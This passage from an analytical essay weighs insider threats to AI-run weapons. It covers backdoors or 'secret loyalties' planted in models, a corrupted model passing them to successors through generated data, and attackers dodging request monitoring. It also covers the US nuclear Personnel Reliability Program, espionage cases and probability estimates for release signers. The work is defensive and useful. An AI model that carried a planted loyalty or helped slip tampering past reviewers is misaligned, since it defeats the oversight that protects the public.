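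The size of the group matters a great deal. If each of *N* insiders has a chance *r* of being turned in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is turned is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

With an invented value for *r* of one in a thousand, this comes to 5% for 50 people, 39% for 500 and 86% for 2,000. Someone who has been turned would still have to get a change past the company's checks, and an army that uses one company's model is exposed only to that company's share of the total.

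AI could shrink the group of staff who can alter a model, because it already writes most of the code at leading companies and does a growing part of their research. But it also lets each remaining person do more. Banerjee thinks that planting a sophisticated secret loyalty would probably be too difficult for one researcher alone, and expects an attacker to direct an automated AI researcher to do it. A plot that would have needed several specialists might then need only one, leaving fewer people who might report it.

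Having fewer staff who can each change more of a model probably increases the risk of tampering, unless companies keep people in the approval process whose only job is to check. Anthropic says it uses Claude to help review routine code changes. This saves time, but if someone has already corrupted Claude, it could let more tampering through. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could also pass a loyalty on to its successor through the training data it generates. A model from a different family would be a safer reviewer, as would a human who understands the change.

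### Why a planted loyalty may be easier to find

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals that nobody intended. His main reason is that a person creates a secret loyalty, which gives investigators more to look for.

An attacker who uses an automated researcher to alter a model must tell it what to do in something close to plain language. A company can therefore monitor what its staff ask of its models, which should be easier than understanding everything a very capable model does. This is a good argument for keeping records of those requests, but it assumes that the attacker can't disguise the request or avoid the monitoring. Banerjee himself worries most about executives, who may be able to avoid the monitoring, and about states. He expects several states to have covert access to AI companies by the time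 AI research is automated.

Whoever secretly alters a model must also want the change to benefit someone. Testers can put the model in realistic situations where a particular president or chief executive would benefit from its misconduct, and a list of 25 or even 2,000 names is short enough to work through. The list may help less with an enforcement system, because a drone can be trained to ignore a painted mark without any information about whom it serves.

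Defenders can also rehearse the attack by planting a loyalty in a copy of their own model and studying the traces it leaves. With misalignment, nobody knows in advance which unintended goals to imitate. Banerjee calls this only a possibility, since different techniques may leave different traces. He also expects discovering a planted loyalty to be more useful than discovering misalignment. A company that catches the person responsible can dismiss him and retrain the model, while misalignment may return in the next model for the same reasons. He concedes that a foreign intelligence service is much harder to remove than an employee.

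His remaining argument is that one conspirator is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, whereas misalignment might affect all of them at once. A government could therefore give the same task to models from several companies and investigate when their answers differ. Buying drones from independent suppliers is based on the same idea. The comparison requires models of roughly equal ability, but Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the rest, which would leave its customers with no comparable model to check its answers against.

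## How the United States guards the people who handle nuclear weapons

AI companies are still deciding how closely to check the staff who can alter a model. The American armed forces faced a similar question decades ago about the people who handle nuclear weapons. Their Personnel Reliability Program is probably the most developed attempt to guard a workforce whose betrayal would be catastrophic. Its rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended May 2022).

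Security clearances control who may read secrets, so they mainly guard against theft, while the Personnel Reliability Program deals more with tampering. Its manual defines access to a weapon as the opportunity to tamper with or modify it. The program covers people with that access, as well as those who guard the weapons or hold the codes.

### Critical and controlled jobs

The programme sorts jobs by what their holders could do. A critical job combines access with the technical knowledge to do something to a weapon that normal monitoring could miss. Missile crews hold critical jobs, as do technicians who modify warheads and staff who prepare launch codes or targeting data. So does anyone who could disrupt equipment whose failure alone might nearly disable the command system. A controlled job involves either access without that knowledge, as a crane operator has, or guarding the weapons. Clerks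 and cooks need no certification. Commanders must keep the number of certified jobs to a minimum and review the list every year.

At the end of 2016 the programme covered 10,603 people, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The Air Force had 5,919 of them, the Navy 3,880, the Marines 693 and the Army 111. Another 36,464 Air Force security staff came under a separate standard for people who carry firearms on duty.

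### From the first interview to decertification

A certifying official, usually a commander who works near the candidate, decides whether to certify them. The official first checks the candidate's clearance, which must be Top Secret for a critical job and at least Secret for a controlled one. The clearance is normally based on an investigation completed in the past five years. A medical officer reads the candidate's health records and reports anything in them that might affect reliability. The official then reviews the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. The candidate also takes drug tests and must show technical promise and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

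Under the manual, heavy debts count as a warning sign because they may tempt someone into crime, and unexplained wealth counts as one because it may come from crime. Officials can disregard the wealth if it came from a legal source.

Certification begins a long period of observation. The official must watch each person's behaviour frequently and may look at police records and credit reports. Everyone in the programme must report their own problems and those of their colleagues. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*, Colonel Zannis Pappas, who managed the Air Force's nuclear operations careers, said that commanders, medical staff and peers at a nuclear base all take part in the monitoring.

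An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them at once, for up to three months at first and a year in all, without starting the formal removal process, called decertification. To decertify someone, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the case. An approved decertification stays on the person's permanent record. Decertification is automatic on some grounds, including drug dealing, the loss of a clearance, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person. This last ground allows removal without proof of any offence.

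The services have to count their decertifications by cause every year, but published evidence on causes is scarce. *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, a study of a similar scheme at the Energy Department, covers 1992 to 2000. Doubts about loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability generally accounted for less than 5% of removals a year. Most removals were for administrative reasons, such as retirement, late paperwork or a change in the job. The low share removed over such doubts could mean either that the screening kept unreliable people out or that it failed to notice them.

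The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program includes psychological screening. The department's *What Is the HRP?* describes an interview at every certification and a written test at the first certification and every third year after that.

### A second person who understands the work

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the codes that control it, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other. Under the Department of Defense manual's definition, a technician does not have access while being watched by someone who is certified and able to detect an unauthorised action. A guard who does not understand the technician's work would not qualify as the observer. The manual also forbids pairing two people who both have only interim certification, because their background investigations are unfinished.

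The two-person rule forces a corrupt technician to recruit a partner or deceive one who knows the job. It protects much less against misconduct that both partners consider normal. In January 2014, Air Force investigators looking into drug use found that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the case involved 92 officers, about half the base's launch crew members. Some had cheated, and others had known about it and kept quiet. None of them was selling secrets, but the programme depends on colleagues reporting one another, and dozens of certified officers had not reported the cheating.

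Drug tests also have gaps. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen over a drug ring at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, where some of them guarded nuclear missiles. Courts-martial convicted six of using or distributing LSD. The military had dropped LSD from its standard drug test in 2006 because so few people tested positive.

### Clearances for hundreds of thousands of contractors

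Contractors come under the Personnel Reliability Program only if their contract involves nuclear duties. For the rest, the government relies on ordinary vetting, which RAND says is used to decide whether someone is fit for employment, a position of public trust or a clearance. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that 743,000 contractor staff had access to classified information in the 2017 fiscal year. That is about 70 times the number in the nuclear programme, and far too many for commanders to know personally.

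The government therefore monitors their records. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) reported that the Pentagon planned to expand its automated checks from 225,000 people in 2015 to a million in 2017. The Pentagon has since enrolled its whole cleared workforce in continuous vetting. These checks can detect an arrest or an unpaid debt soon after it happens, instead of years later at the next investigation, but not a small cash bribe like Roque's or a grievance that someone has kept to themselves.

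They are also unlikely to notice a romance. David Slater, a retired Army officer, worked as a civilian in a classified space at US Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces. The Department of Justice says he held a Top Secret clearance there from August 2021 to April 2022 and pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass on secret defence information. Prosecutors said he had sent it through a foreign dating site to someone who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine.

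The Navy took a different approach in 2015, when it ordered a cut in the number of "privileged users" with unusually broad access to its computers. An organisation that cannot detect every corrupt administrator can still reduce its risk by employing fewer administrators, which does not require judging anyone's character.

### Polygraphs and false alarms

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions, for example about secret contacts with foreigners. People in certain nuclear command jobs must take random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). But a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Aldrich Ames, who gave the KGB Tolkachev's name, passed two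 polygraph tests while he was spying.

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose that 10 people in a workforce of 10,000 would betray it. A test flags 80% of them, and also flags 5% of honest people by mistake. These numbers are invented, and kinder to the test than the research justifies. It would flag 8 of the 10 traitors and about 500 of the 9,990 honest people. If *r* is the share of traitors, *s* the chance that the test flags a traitor and *f* the chance that it flags an honest person, the chance that someone who fails is a traitor is

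*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*) = 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.04995) ≈ 1.6%

A second test of the same quality, given only to those who failed the first, would raise this to about 20% if the two tests made their mistakes independently. But some traitors who failed the first test would pass the second, so on average only 6.4 of the original 10 would fail both. Independence is also doubtful, because an honest person who panics at the first test may well panic again.

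An employer's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the test. Dismissing 508 people to remove 8 would wreck most organisations, but briefly suspending all 508 might be bearable. This is why the nuclear programme's easy suspensions suit weak evidence. Dismissed employees also keep what they know, as the CIA found with Edward Lee Howard.

Even temporary suspensions can do harm if officials use them too freely. The Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2013), by a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, described the Personnel Reliability Program as "mired in bureaucratic excesses". Many officers and enlisted staff thought the program had become an exercise in perfect record-keeping. By 2014 a sprained ankle or an eye appointment could lead to a suspension. Some conscientious people avoided medical care so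 they would not let their team down, and others claimed stress to get out of a difficult duty.

The rules did more harm because they led people to hide problems that their commander needed to know about than because of the time spent on paperwork. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites an internal estimate that the work at base level took nearly 38,000 hours in 2012 for 12,000 airmen, or about three hours each.

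The Pentagon has since simplified the programme. GAO reports that inspectors now spend less time auditing files and more time asking staff how they would handle particular situations. The Air Force moved its security forces to the separate firearms standard, which probably explains much of the fall in the number of airmen in the programme, from 12,000 in 2012 to 5,919 in 2016. The changes should give commanders more room for judgement, but they also make the programme depend more on how good each commander is.

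### The spy in the insider-threat division

An insider-threat office looks for signs that an organisation's staff may betray it, often by monitoring their computers and collecting reports from colleagues. Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, worked in such an office. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that the FBI began investigating him in March 2025 over an email in which he criticised the Trump administration and offered classified information to a "friendly foreign government". Like Tolkachev, he volunteered and had a political motive.

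FBI agents posed as the foreign government and arranged a dead drop, a place where one person leaves material for another to collect. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* that the FBI did this to intercept the material. Agents arrested the intelligence agency employee on 29 May 2025 after he used the drop, and he pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. ClearanceJobs cites a Washington Post report that he had meant to help Germany.

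The Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* confirms that Laatsch worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division when he was arrested. It dates his start at the agency to 2019, but he may have joined the division later. JNS's *Former US Defense Intelligence staffer pleads guilty* reports, citing court documents, that he had access to special access programmes, which have tighter restrictions than ordinary Top Secret material.

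Laatsch had passed the government's checks for a sensitive job and worked beside people whose job was to find insider threats. Prosecutors said he copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk, which leaves no download for monitoring software to record. The FBI opened its case because of a tip. Published accounts do not say who sent it, but a friendly government has good reasons to report an offer of secrets, while a hostile one would probably have quietly accepted. His arrest is therefore weak evidence that the agency would have caught someone who made the same offer to Russia or China.

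Williams oversaw Trenchant's leak inquiry, so the case also raises the problem of who checks the people responsible for security. The nuclear programme partly addresses this by requiring a more senior official to screen certifying officials before they may judge anyone else. Commanders of nuclear units also hold critical jobs themselves. However, the senior official needs certification only if other duties in the programme require it.

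### Weekly updates and remote engineers

The nature of the work is a bigger obstacle to a similar programme for AI than the number of people. Banerjee's rough guess of at most 2,000 possible masters for a secretly loyal model, most of them company insiders, is less than a fifth of the number of people certified for nuclear work in 2016. A warhead sits in a guarded place and rarely changes, so an army can send two qualified technicians every time someone opens it. They follow written instructions, and the second technician can check each step against them. A software team may change its code or model every week, and a reviewer has to judge whether each unfamiliar change was made honestly.

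A competent reviewer can try to spot an unauthorised change in code, though Lasse Collin seems to have missed Jia Tan's deliberate typo. An engineer who adjusts model weights while a colleague watches would still have access under the nuclear manual's definition, because the colleague sees only numbers and could not detect an unauthorised act. Threshold signing, which applies the two-person rule to a release, has the same weakness. Companies would do better to have the second person check things a human can judge, such as changes to the training data and the instructions for a training run.

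The nuclear programme relies on daily observation, which remote work weakens. The Department of Defense manual allows for people whom their commander cannot routinely observe, but only as exceptions. Each needs a plan to make up for the missing observation, such as extra interviews, drug tests or credit checks. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must approve the exception, and the Pentagon reviews it every year. Everyone on a software team that works from home would be an exception. A company could bring the few engineers with the most power into a guarded office and let the others work remotely but not release anything.

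Some of the rules would also be hard to impose on civilians. A ban on anyone who has ever taken LSD would exclude some good engineers from an AI company, though past use has little to do with whether someone would accept a bribe. Access to medical records might discourage staff from seeking treatment, as it did in the Air Force. A company that wants to detect bribery has better reason to ask about debts, unexplained income and approaches by foreigners.

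The arrangement for contractors deserves copying. A government official named in the contract certifies a contractor's nuclear staff, so the company's own managers do not have the final word. Such an official could have given Trenchant's developers someone other than Williams to report to. But under the manual, certifying officials should have enough personal contact with their people to judge them, and an official who visits a drone maker twice a year would mostly see records.

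The manual covers some people who never touch a warhead, including those who control nuclear mission data on computer media, so it could cover an engineer who updated AI software for nuclear command. It does not cover an engineer who retrains a fleet of conventionally armed patrol drones, however many drones receive the update. At most, that engineer might need an ordinary clearance. The Pentagon could close much of the gap by applying the manual's test for equipment whose failure might nearly disable the whole system to the people who sign software releases, administer build systems or can change training data. Some classified weapons programmes may already have such a rule, but outsiders could not check.

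## What the cases show about recruiting and guarding engineers

The nuclear programme tries to judge in advance who might betray it. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) provides the broadest public evidence on people who have betrayed their country, covering 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences. Katherine Herbig wrote it for a Pentagon research centre set up in 1986, after the Navy radioman John Walker was found to have spied for 20 years. She groups the offenders by when they began: 68 before 1980, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 onwards. They passed on secrets or restricted goods, or tried to, so the study is evidence about theft rather than tampering.

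### More contractors, fewer soldiers

Contractors made up 21% of the people who began spying after 1990, compared with 12% and 11% in the two earlier groups. The share in the uniformed military fell from about half to 24%, while civil servants stayed at 22%. Most of the others, including a truck driver and a taekwondo instructor, had jobs with no obvious link to secrets.

These figures fit the idea that spying has moved from soldiers towards technical staff, but they do not show that contractors are easier to recruit as spies. The government hired many more contractors after the September 2001 attacks, and Herbig thinks this probably explains the rise. She has no count of the contractors who stayed loyal, so nobody can calculate from her data what share of contractors became spies. The numbers are also so small that one extra contractor would move the figure by 1.5 percentage points.

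Classic espionage, meaning passing controlled security information to a foreign government, fell from about 95% of cases in the earlier group to 78% in the later one, as prosecutors brought more cases over leaks and illegal exports. In one of the export cases, physics professor John Reece Roth let Chinese and Iranian students work on Air Force drone research after people had warned him it was illegal.

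About 60% of the post-1990 group volunteered. Of the 27 who were recruited, 16 were recruited by a foreign intelligence service and 11 by friends or relatives. About 43% of the group held no security clearance when they began spying, up from 18% in the earliest group. In the whole study, 62 people had no clearance, and 21 of them relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets. Vetting only the engineers would therefore leave out spouses and others who could obtain secrets through them.

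Herbig's tables show that 37 of the 67 people, or 55%, were at least partly after money. It was the only or main motive for 25 of them, and loyalty to another country or cause was the main one for 24. The report's summary says that money was a motive for 28%, but that is its share of the 134 motives recorded, where each person counts once under each motive. Herbig also found that 68% received no payment, which understates the importance of money. The figure covers only the 50 people whose payments are known, and in the study as a whole about half of the unpaid were caught before they could pass anything on.

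Sixteen of the post-1990 offenders are known to have been paid. Three of them received $100,000 or more and none received $1 million, so the $1.3 million Peter Williams got from the Russian broker is more than any of them is known to have received.

Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, resembles the engineers who maintain enforcement systems more than most of the 209 do. He worked on the network that controls American military satellites. When he lost his access in 2011, he retired and kept technical data, which he sold for $5,000 to an FBI agent who he thought represented China. This was theft, but the data could have helped a buyer disrupt or destroy the satellite system.

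The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest, a trend Herbig calls heartening. Part of that fall must come from the data ending in 2015, because they could not include someone who began in 2008 and was still undetected seven years later.

### Newer evidence from Europe and the Lemma case

The Swedish Defence Research Agency has since studied 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024. Russia was behind 47 of the cases. According to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, more than half of the spies received money, which is a higher share than Herbig found. The Swedish researchers counted only convictions, and Russia now hires many people for small jobs. Another study, *Russia's low-level agents*, covers 145 such people from 2022 to 2025 and calls them "cheap and plentiful". The most common method in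 the Swedish data was taking photographs, Nordic Defence Sector reports. Many of these spies are probably more like Igor D'iu than like an engineer who can alter a drone.

Abraham Lemma had insider access as a computer contractor at the State Department, the Justice Department and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. On 3 November 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass secret defence information to the Ethiopian government. The Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) says he used an IT administrator's access and held a Top Secret clearance. He agreed to a sentence of 120 to 262 months, which the judge is due to set in April 2027.

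Lemma spied from 2021 until his arrest in August 2023. He copied some secrets by hand and carried the notes out of secure buildings, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopian-American Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026), and investigators said he put other material on discs. He sent Ethiopian officials maps and satellite images of their opponents in a civil war. The Associated Press' *US contractor admits passing top-secret information to Ethiopia* (2026) quotes his message to one contact: "We have to finish these people once and for all." Ethiopian officials used what he sent in military operations, which shows that a thief can affect what weapons do without touching their software. The Justice Department has not said which operations these were or whether anyone died.

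Lemma may have acted for money as well as politics. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the FBI's 2023 affidavit alleged he had deposited more than $55,000 in suspected payments. He also tried to talk a bank employee out of filing the report required for a large cash deposit, according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department IT administrator indicted on charges of leaking intelligence reports*.

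The State Department found him during a 60-day review of its classified networks, begun after the airman Jack Teixeira posted military secrets online. CBS News' *State Dept IT contractor charged with espionage* also describes 31 connections to his accounts from Ethiopia in ten weeks, some of them while he was elsewhere. Investigators concluded that he had let someone else in. An engineer who shared a login to a drone maker's build system would not need to know how to plant a backdoor, because the foreign intelligence service could do it.

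### Twelve cases compared

The table leaves out Linwei Ding and the ByteDance intern, because nobody has shown that either of them was working for an outside paymaster.

| Case | Role | Theft or tampering | Recruit, volunteer or deceived | Motive | Duration | What exposed it | Guard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolkachev | Radar designer | Theft | Volunteer | Politics, later also pay | About 7 years | A former CIA officer | Building passes and library cards |
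| Crypto AG | Owners and a few managers | Tampering, to allow theft | Spy agencies bought the firm | Friendship and money at first | Over 40 years | A leaked CIA history | Customers' own tests |
| Williams | General manager | Theft | Volunteer | Mainly greed | 3 years | Code that reached a foreign broker | Offline network, and an inquiry he oversaw |
| XZ Utils | Co-maintainer | Tampering | Maintainer deceived | Unknown | 29 months | An engineer who noticed slow logins | Review of releases |
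| SolarWinds | No known insider | Tampering | Intruders in the build system | Russian espionage | About 14 months from the first test | A customer that had been hacked | Source code review and signature |
| Bybit | Supplier's developer, then the signers | Tampering | Deceived | North Korean theft | 17 days | The missing money | Three signatures |
| C&M Software | Junior technician | False orders through a working system | Recruit | Money | Under 4 months | A call from another bank | Password and signature checks |
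| Coinbase | Outsourced support agents | Theft | Recruits | Money | About 8 months, by one lawsuit | Coinbase's inquiries | Network logs |
| Tesla | Employee | Planned theft | Approached, but refused | None | Weeks | The employee's report | None |
| D'iu (alleged) | Outsider | Surveillance | Recruit | Pay and patriotism | About 4 months | A woman he followed | No guard outside the office |
| Laatsch | Computer specialist | Theft | Volunteer | Politics | About 3 months | A tip to the FBI | Vetting and computer monitoring |
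| Lemma | Computer contractor | Theft | Unclear who approached whom | Ethiopian politics, perhaps money | Over 2 years | A special review | Clearance and access controls |

Routine checks by an employer exposed hardly any of these people. Even the review that exposed Lemma was prompted by someone else's leak. Williams might still be selling tools if his customer had not resold them, and Tolkachev's institute never identified him. The sample makes routine checks look weaker than they are, because it leaves out applicants who failed vetting. But it does suggest that an insider who passes vetting is more likely to be exposed by the people he supplies than by his employer.

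The guards mostly failed because they confirmed that a person or a file had approval and took that as evidence that the action was proper. Tolkachev was allowed to borrow the papers, Roque's password was genuine, and Jia Tan was authorized to sign a release.

The volunteers mostly had better jobs than the recruits. Tolkachev and Williams knew what their secrets were worth and negotiated the price, while Roque and the Coinbase support agents sold access for whatever they were offered. An employer that guards only against strangers approaching its staff will miss the volunteers, who are the majority in Herbig's data.

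Thieves also went undetected longer than most people who tampered with systems, because copying a system doesn't change how it works. Crypto AG is the exception, because its altered machines also seemed to work normally.

None of these cases involves a bribed engineer who altered a weapon. Roque comes closest, but the system he helped the thieves misuse moved money. The cases show separately that some technical staff will take a bribe and that altered files can get past honest reviewers. It is reasonable to infer that a bribed engineer could get altered files past an army's reviewers, but nobody has seen it happen.

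### Twenty signers

Suppose that 20 people can sign updates for a fleet of patrol drones, that one signature is enough, and that each person has a 0.1% chance of being someone an adversary can turn. The 0.1% is an assumption. If the 20 are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them can be turned is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.0198

or about 2%. If every update needs two signatures, the adversary must find at least two such people, so the chance of finding exactly one has to come off as well:

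1 − 0.999²⁰ − 20(0.001)(0.999)¹⁹ ≈ 0.00019

That is about 0.02%, a hundred times smaller, for the price of one more signature.

Drawing the two signers by lot for each update would help further. Twenty people make 190 possible pairs, so if exactly two of them are corrupt, each update has a 1 in 190 chance of going to that pair. With weekly updates, they would wait more than three and a half years on average, and in that time one of them might resign or confess. The draw has to be binding, or they will swap shifts to sign together.

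### Friends, managers and patient spy services

The hundredfold gain depends on the signers being independent, and people who work together seldom are. In the Swedish study a third of the convicted spies acted with others, such as partners or colleagues. Suppose that a signer who has been turned has a 10% chance of bringing in a friend from the same team. The chance of two corrupt signers is then at least

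0.0198 × 0.1 ≈ 0.002

or 0.2%, ten times the figure for independent signers.

If the signers share a manager who can choose who signs, or can tell two busy subordinates to approve a file without looking at it, the adversary needs to recruit only the manager. Williams had that kind of authority at Trenchant. At the same 0.1% chance, such a manager alone adds five times as much risk as all the independent pairs combined.

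An intelligence service can also raise each signer's 0.1% chance of being turned, by studying the signers for years and approaching them when they are in debt or angry. If it raises that chance tenfold, to 1%, the chance that at least two can be turned rises to about 1.7%. This makes the two-person rule about 90 times more likely to fail.

Herbig describes how patient foreign intelligence services can be. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student in Washington. The next year she befriended and recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading specialist on Cuba and spied for 17 years. In another case, Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer in New Orleans, cultivated two Defense Department officials for a Chinese handler. One of them, Gregg Bergersen, believed his information was going to Taiwan. A service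 that controlled two release signers could have both approve the same file without either needing to know about the other.

Links between spies help investigators too. The FBI learned about Velazquez by questioning Montes, and found Kuo's name in the address book of another suspected Chinese agent. It arrested Kuo at the home of his other source, James Fondren, which led it to Fondren. But those arrests came years after the spying began, and a malicious update could reach a whole fleet overnight.

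### A hundred thousand soldiers

If the same 0.1% of a human army of 100,000 could be turned, an adversary could expect to find about 100 such soldiers and would be practically certain to find some. Soldiers still sell secrets, sometimes in groups. Court Watch describes a case in which prosecutors allege that a lieutenant and a sergeant at one base in Washington state sold military documents to Chinese buyers through a former soldier. But each of the 100 could betray only what he has access to. He could sell a document or leave a gate open, but the other 99,900 would carry on as before. A bribed general could do far more, though he would still need his troops to obey him.

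The two forces can be compared by the share that an adversary can expect to control. For the human army it is 0.1%. If the drones have replaced all 100,000 soldiers and all take the same update, the expected share is simply the chance of a corrupt release:

| Rule for releasing an update | Expected share of the force |
|---|---|
| Human army, no updates | 0.1% |
| Any one of 20 signers | 2% |
| Any two of 20, independent | 0.02% |
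| Any two of 20, with a 10% chance of bringing in a friend | At least 0.2% |

The automated force is 20 times worse than the army if one signature is enough, and about five times better if two independent people have to sign. That advantage disappears if the signers recruit their friends or, even with independent signers, if each person's chance of being turned rises above roughly 0.5%.

Averages make an automated force look safer than it is. In most years nobody would illicitly control any of the drones, but in a bad year someone would control the whole fleet through a single backdoor. That person might be able to seize the capital, which a hundred corrupt soldiers scattered across the country could not do. A government should be willing to accept a good deal of petty corruption to avoid that outcome.

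The calculation also covers only the signers. If 20 trainers can each change the data without a second person's approval, the risk goes back up to 2%.

### Is a small workforce easier to guard?

The best reply is that 20 signers are much easier to pay well, guard and vet than 100,000 soldiers. An extra $100,000 a year for each signer would cost $2 million, while the same raise for the army would cost $10 billion. The signers can work in one guarded office with a qualified colleague beside them. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest people would flag about 5,000 soldiers, far too many to investigate properly. It would flag only about one signer, and investigators could spend months on that person.

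This argument is strong, especially on vetting and supervision. Higher pay is less reliable, because Williams was already very well paid and money was the sole or main motive for only 37% of Herbig's most recent group. A raise would probably make more difference with the subcontractors who label pictures, but there are more of them than signers, and nobody is proposing to pay them an extra $100,000.

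A small group is also easier for the adversary to study. A small team could compile files on 20 signers, similar to those D'iu's handlers allegedly kept, but could not do the same for an army. Close colleagues may notice when one of them is in trouble, or they may cover for one another, as the missile officers at Malmstrom did.

Controls are also uneven across employers. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), from an American association of intelligence agencies and contractors, says large firms often have dedicated staff for insider threats, while small companies and universities often can't afford them, even when they are developing technology with military uses.

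Requiring every small business to meet the standards of a large contractor could backfire by driving some of them out of the defence industry. INSA cites a finding that regulation and economic pressure together cut the number of small businesses in the American defence industry by 40% in ten years. If more of them leave, armies will buy from fewer suppliers, and each supplier's engineers will be able to alter more machines. The government could avoid some of this by paying for the controls itself, as INSA recommends.

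The reply therefore works well for the release signers, whom an army can name and count, but less well for everyone who handles the model before it reaches them. An adversary who finds the signers well paid and closely watched can target the labelling subcontractor instead. The 20 signers could then all be honest and still approve a compromised model without knowing it.
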